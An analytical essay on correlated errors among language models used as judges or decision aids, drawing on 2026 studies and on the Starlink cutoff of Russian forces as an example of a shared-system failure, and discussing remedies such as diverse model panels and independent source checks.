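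Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models which of two answers was better and calculated how many independent judges each group of models was equivalent to. They used the formula *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), which divides the number of judges, *n*, by the factor by which the correlation between their errors, ρ, raises the variance. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

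Adding more models soon stops helping, because the formula approaches 1/ρ as *n* grows. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine leading models. A panel with that correlation would be worth no more than about 2.6 independent votes, however many models it included.

Even these figures can understate how often all units fail together, because they describe only pairs. Suppose three units each err on half of all days, and each pair errs together on a quarter of days, as it would if the units were independent. All three might err together on a quarter of days, with exactly one erring on each remaining day. Or all three might never err together, with each pair erring on a different quarter of days and no unit erring on the rest. The correlation between any two units is zero in both cases.

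Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 math problems. All 67 gave a wrong answer on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 percent, while the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3 percent. Seventeen problems are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference matters to an army deciding how large a reserve it needs.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently at random, an applicant would have a 0.3 percent chance of getting no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent of applicants got none, though some may have been unsuitable for the job. Correlated mistakes can still be worth accepting. In another simulation, each firm hired one person, and firms made their best hires when they used the newest models.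 Kim and colleagues attribute this to those models' accuracy, which outweighed their greater tendency to make the same mistakes.

### Russia's loss of Starlink

Networks can also cause correlated failures. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, has never officially been available to Russian forces, but they smuggled in terminals through other countries. By early 2026 they were using it to send drone video to command posts and to guide small groups of infantry between positions. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) describes how Russia also put terminals on cheap strike drones, which could hit moving vehicles up to 100 kilometers behind the front.

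On January 27, a Russian drone reportedly controlled through Starlink hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region. Within days, Ukraine and SpaceX blocked terminals moving faster than 90 kilometers an hour, according to The Insider's *No connection* (2026). They then restricted service in Ukraine to registered terminals. *Russians cut off from the Starlink system*, an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW, dates the cutoff of unregistered terminals to February 5.

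The effects were quick. Russian military bloggers described command posts without video, and one wrote that "support for the actions of every assault trooper disappeared." *Starlink Surprise* (Ryan, 2026) reports that assaults halted in many areas. Ground robots that had carried supplies also lost their connection, so soldiers went back to driving trucks and motorcycles, which were more vulnerable to drones.

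It is harder to tell how much the Russian army's fighting ability fell. Ukraine's General Staff counted 338 engagements on February 1 and no more than 200 on any day of the following week. But The Insider also reports that Russia averaged about 180 attacks a day in January and February, so February 1 was unusually busy and the next week was close to normal.

Ukraine then made its most successful advance since the summer of 2023, in the Zaporizhzhia and Dnipropetrovsk regions. Calculations from the Institute for the Study of War's data put the gain at just over 200 square kilometers in less than a week, but The Insider also gives a more conservative estimate of 49. OSW describes a reported advance of 5 kilometers near Dobropillia. Some Ukrainian sources, including the mapping group DeepState, replied that Russia had never captured the towns there and that they lay in a contested gray zone.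 Disagreement over who held such places beforehand may explain part of the difference between the estimates.

The cause of the advance is also uncertain. NATO officials credited the Starlink cutoff, while The Counteroffensive's *How Elon’s satellites nearly led to Ukrainian disaster* reports only that Ukraine "may have exploited" it. Ukraine had also moved large forces to the area. Over the same days, Russian troops gained ground southeast of Sloviansk and captured the town of Shakhove, according to OSW. The cutoff affected Russian units along the whole front, so it alone cannot explain why they lost ground in one area and gained it in others.

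The cutoff clearly reduced some of the Russian drone forces' abilities, since Rubikon, Russia's main drone unit, posted no videos of strikes deep behind Ukrainian lines after the start of February. Russian officials denied that the forces had become less effective, but the Institute for the Study of War judged only that Russia could continue its strikes closer to the front. By February 9, Russia was delivering large numbers of terminals for its own satellites, but soldiers complained that wind and snow knocked the bulky dishes out of position and that the connection was too slow for live video.

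### Centralized command or a lost connection

An army that delegated most decisions would also have suffered from losing Starlink, though not in every way.

| What Russian forces lost | Would an army that delegates have lost it too? |
|---|---|
| Strike drones steered by satellite | Yes |
| Live video for aiming artillery | Yes |
| Remote-controlled supply robots | Yes |
| Officers guiding soldiers from screen to screen | Yes, but its soldiers would have depended on it less |

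Centralized command probably made the last loss worse. Soldiers who were used to a command post choosing their route could not easily plan their own. Better-prepared soldiers could have continued, but without drone video they would still have been in more danger. None of the accounts distinguishes assaults that stopped because soldiers had no instructions from those that officers canceled for lack of video or artillery support.

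The effect is harder to isolate because Russia was at the same time restricting Telegram, a messaging app its troops also used. The Insider reports that soldiers using Gazprom's substitute satellite service could reach Telegram only through a paid VPN. Some of the confusion may therefore have come from those restrictions.

Ukraine had a smaller version of the problem on the night of October 14, when SpaceX restricted some Ukrainian accounts without warning at the White House's request, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). Drones began losing their connections above 160 kilometers an hour, and several operations failed. The limit fell to between 60 and 80 kilometers an hour the next day and rose again a day later. Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) notes that Ukraine's command and communications depend directly on satellite links.

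Ukrainian units often have considerable freedom to experiment, but this could not keep their drones connected under the Starlink restrictions. However, NV's *Starlink restrictions won't affect Ukraine's ability to strike targets in Russia* (2026) cites the Institute for the Study of War's finding that long-range strikes inside Russia could continue, because Ukrainian forces already had no Starlink access there.

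### Fixing an error once

Shared systems also have an advantage when something goes wrong, because one fix can correct the error for everyone. Suppose each unit has a 1 percent chance of noticing a fault on a given day. A unit with its own system would take 100 days on average to discover it. If 100 units share the system, the chance that at least one of them notices the fault on the first day is 63 percent. That unit's report can then protect the other 99, if it reaches someone with the authority to correct the fault.

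An update to a language model can change its performance for all its users at once. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested language models on rules with chains of exceptions, such as whether an insurance policy covers a claim. A failure found in earlier tests later disappeared, and the current version of GPT-5.4 got all 74 cases in that set right. On another set, Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy rose from 89.7 percent in March to 98.5 percent in April, although the model's name had not changed. Users got these improvements without doing anything, but an update that makes a model worse can reach them just as quietly.

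Leaving decisions to people doesn't guarantee independent errors either. Officers who attended the same schools and studied the same battles, as mission command encourages, may overlook the same things. People with different training can also make the same mistakes if they defer to the same software. If 100 inexperienced radiologists in separate hospitals deferred as often as those in the mammography experiment, about 80 would be wrong after the same bad suggestion.

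There is little direct evidence on whether people make more independent errors than AI models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* suggests that the shortage of independent votes is specific to language models. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) reports a study of company filings in which two human experts disagreed on 17 of 100 cases and two language models disagreed on 14. But on six of the 86 cases where the models agreed, both experts chose a different answer.

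A shared model may also be accurate enough to justify the risk. Suppose each of the army's 100 units would err on 15 percent of days if it used only its own judgment. With the shared model from the first example, two units err on most days and 52 err on six days in 100. The model prevents two-thirds of the errors, so a company that could survive the bad days should use it. An army that could lose a war on one bad day might reasonably accept more errors to have them spread out.

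### Combining different models

Using several models is the most obvious remedy, but the gains are usually modest. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured how often two models both accept the same false claim. With one method of reading the models' judgments, the correlation between errors was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But both models accepted 8.9 percent of false claims in different-family pairs, compared with 9.8 percent in same-family pairs. With another method, different-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

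Two inaccurate models will often be wrong together even by chance. If each wrongly accepts a share *p* of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share they both accept is *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 20 percent, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces their shared errors from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each model's error rate to 15 percent reduces them to 6.8 percent. An organization choosing a second model should therefore not give up much accuracy to get a different supplier.

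Choosing models that behave differently works somewhat better. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared how 38 models answered open-ended prompts and used the differences to select groups of five. On unrelated tests, these groups' majority votes were wrong on 11.4% of questions, compared with 12.7% for equally capable groups. Tieman and Markou found little diversity to exploit, even though the models came from 20 providers.

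Panels of models only sometimes beat their best member. In the Colombian law test, a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent. But in *SynthAVE* (2026), a test of product data for online shops, a panel of 21 judges did better than any single judge, even though it was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites software research in which combining models also helped, but improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the models' errors had been independent.

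A panel can also make results steadier without making them more accurate, because its judges may all share a mistaken idea, about logistics for example. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) used AI judges to decide the outcomes of moves in wargames. Removing one of four judges changed 3.8 percent of outcomes. When there was only one judge, replacing it with another changed 7.9 percent. The paper acknowledges that the comparison is unfair, since replacing the only judge is a bigger change than dropping one of four.

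### Checking the source and practicing without the network

If a file is outdated, adding more models that read it won't reveal that a building has become a school. A check needs different information and enough authority to change the decision. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) replaced one vote on a panel of seven AI judges with a signal from a separate verification procedure. This raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points when the vote was 4–3, but changed nothing when at least five judges agreed. Shared errors often produce such lopsided votes, so an independent check would protect more if it could suspend a decision instead of casting one vote among many.

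Checking the source documents can reveal errors that remain even when several AI systems agree. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* examined a system for finding certain debt conditions in company filings. In 220 sampled filings, all four AI systems had agreed that there was nothing to flag. Other language models read those filings in full and found a condition that should have been flagged in 16 of them. Because these readers were also AI models, they may have missed some too.

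An easier check is to ask a model about a claim and its opposite. If two models both accept that a building is in military use and that it is not, they must share a mistake. Gorbett and colleagues used this method to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. But it cannot detect consistent mistakes, such as when two models both call a school a barracks and deny that it is anything else. When models are trained to answer consistently, a larger share of their mistakes are of this kind.

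The equivalent remedies for a shared network are a second means of communication and practice at working without the network or its backup. After the Starlink cutoff, Russian troops turned to radios, field telephones, fiber-optic cables and other satellites. These restored some communication, but the large satellite dishes often revealed where company and battalion command posts were, and drones attacked the antennas of wireless links. A backup also gives little protection if it depends on the same supplier or power source as the main network.

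Practice without the network has the least evidence behind it. The accounts of the cutoff do not compare Russian units that had trained for it with units that had not, so they cannot show how much training would have helped. An army could find out by choosing units at random, giving half of them this practice, and then disconnecting all of them without warning during exercises. It would need to measure how well the units carried out their task as well as how quickly they reconnected, because a unit that waits to hear from headquarters may reconnect first and still fail at its task.
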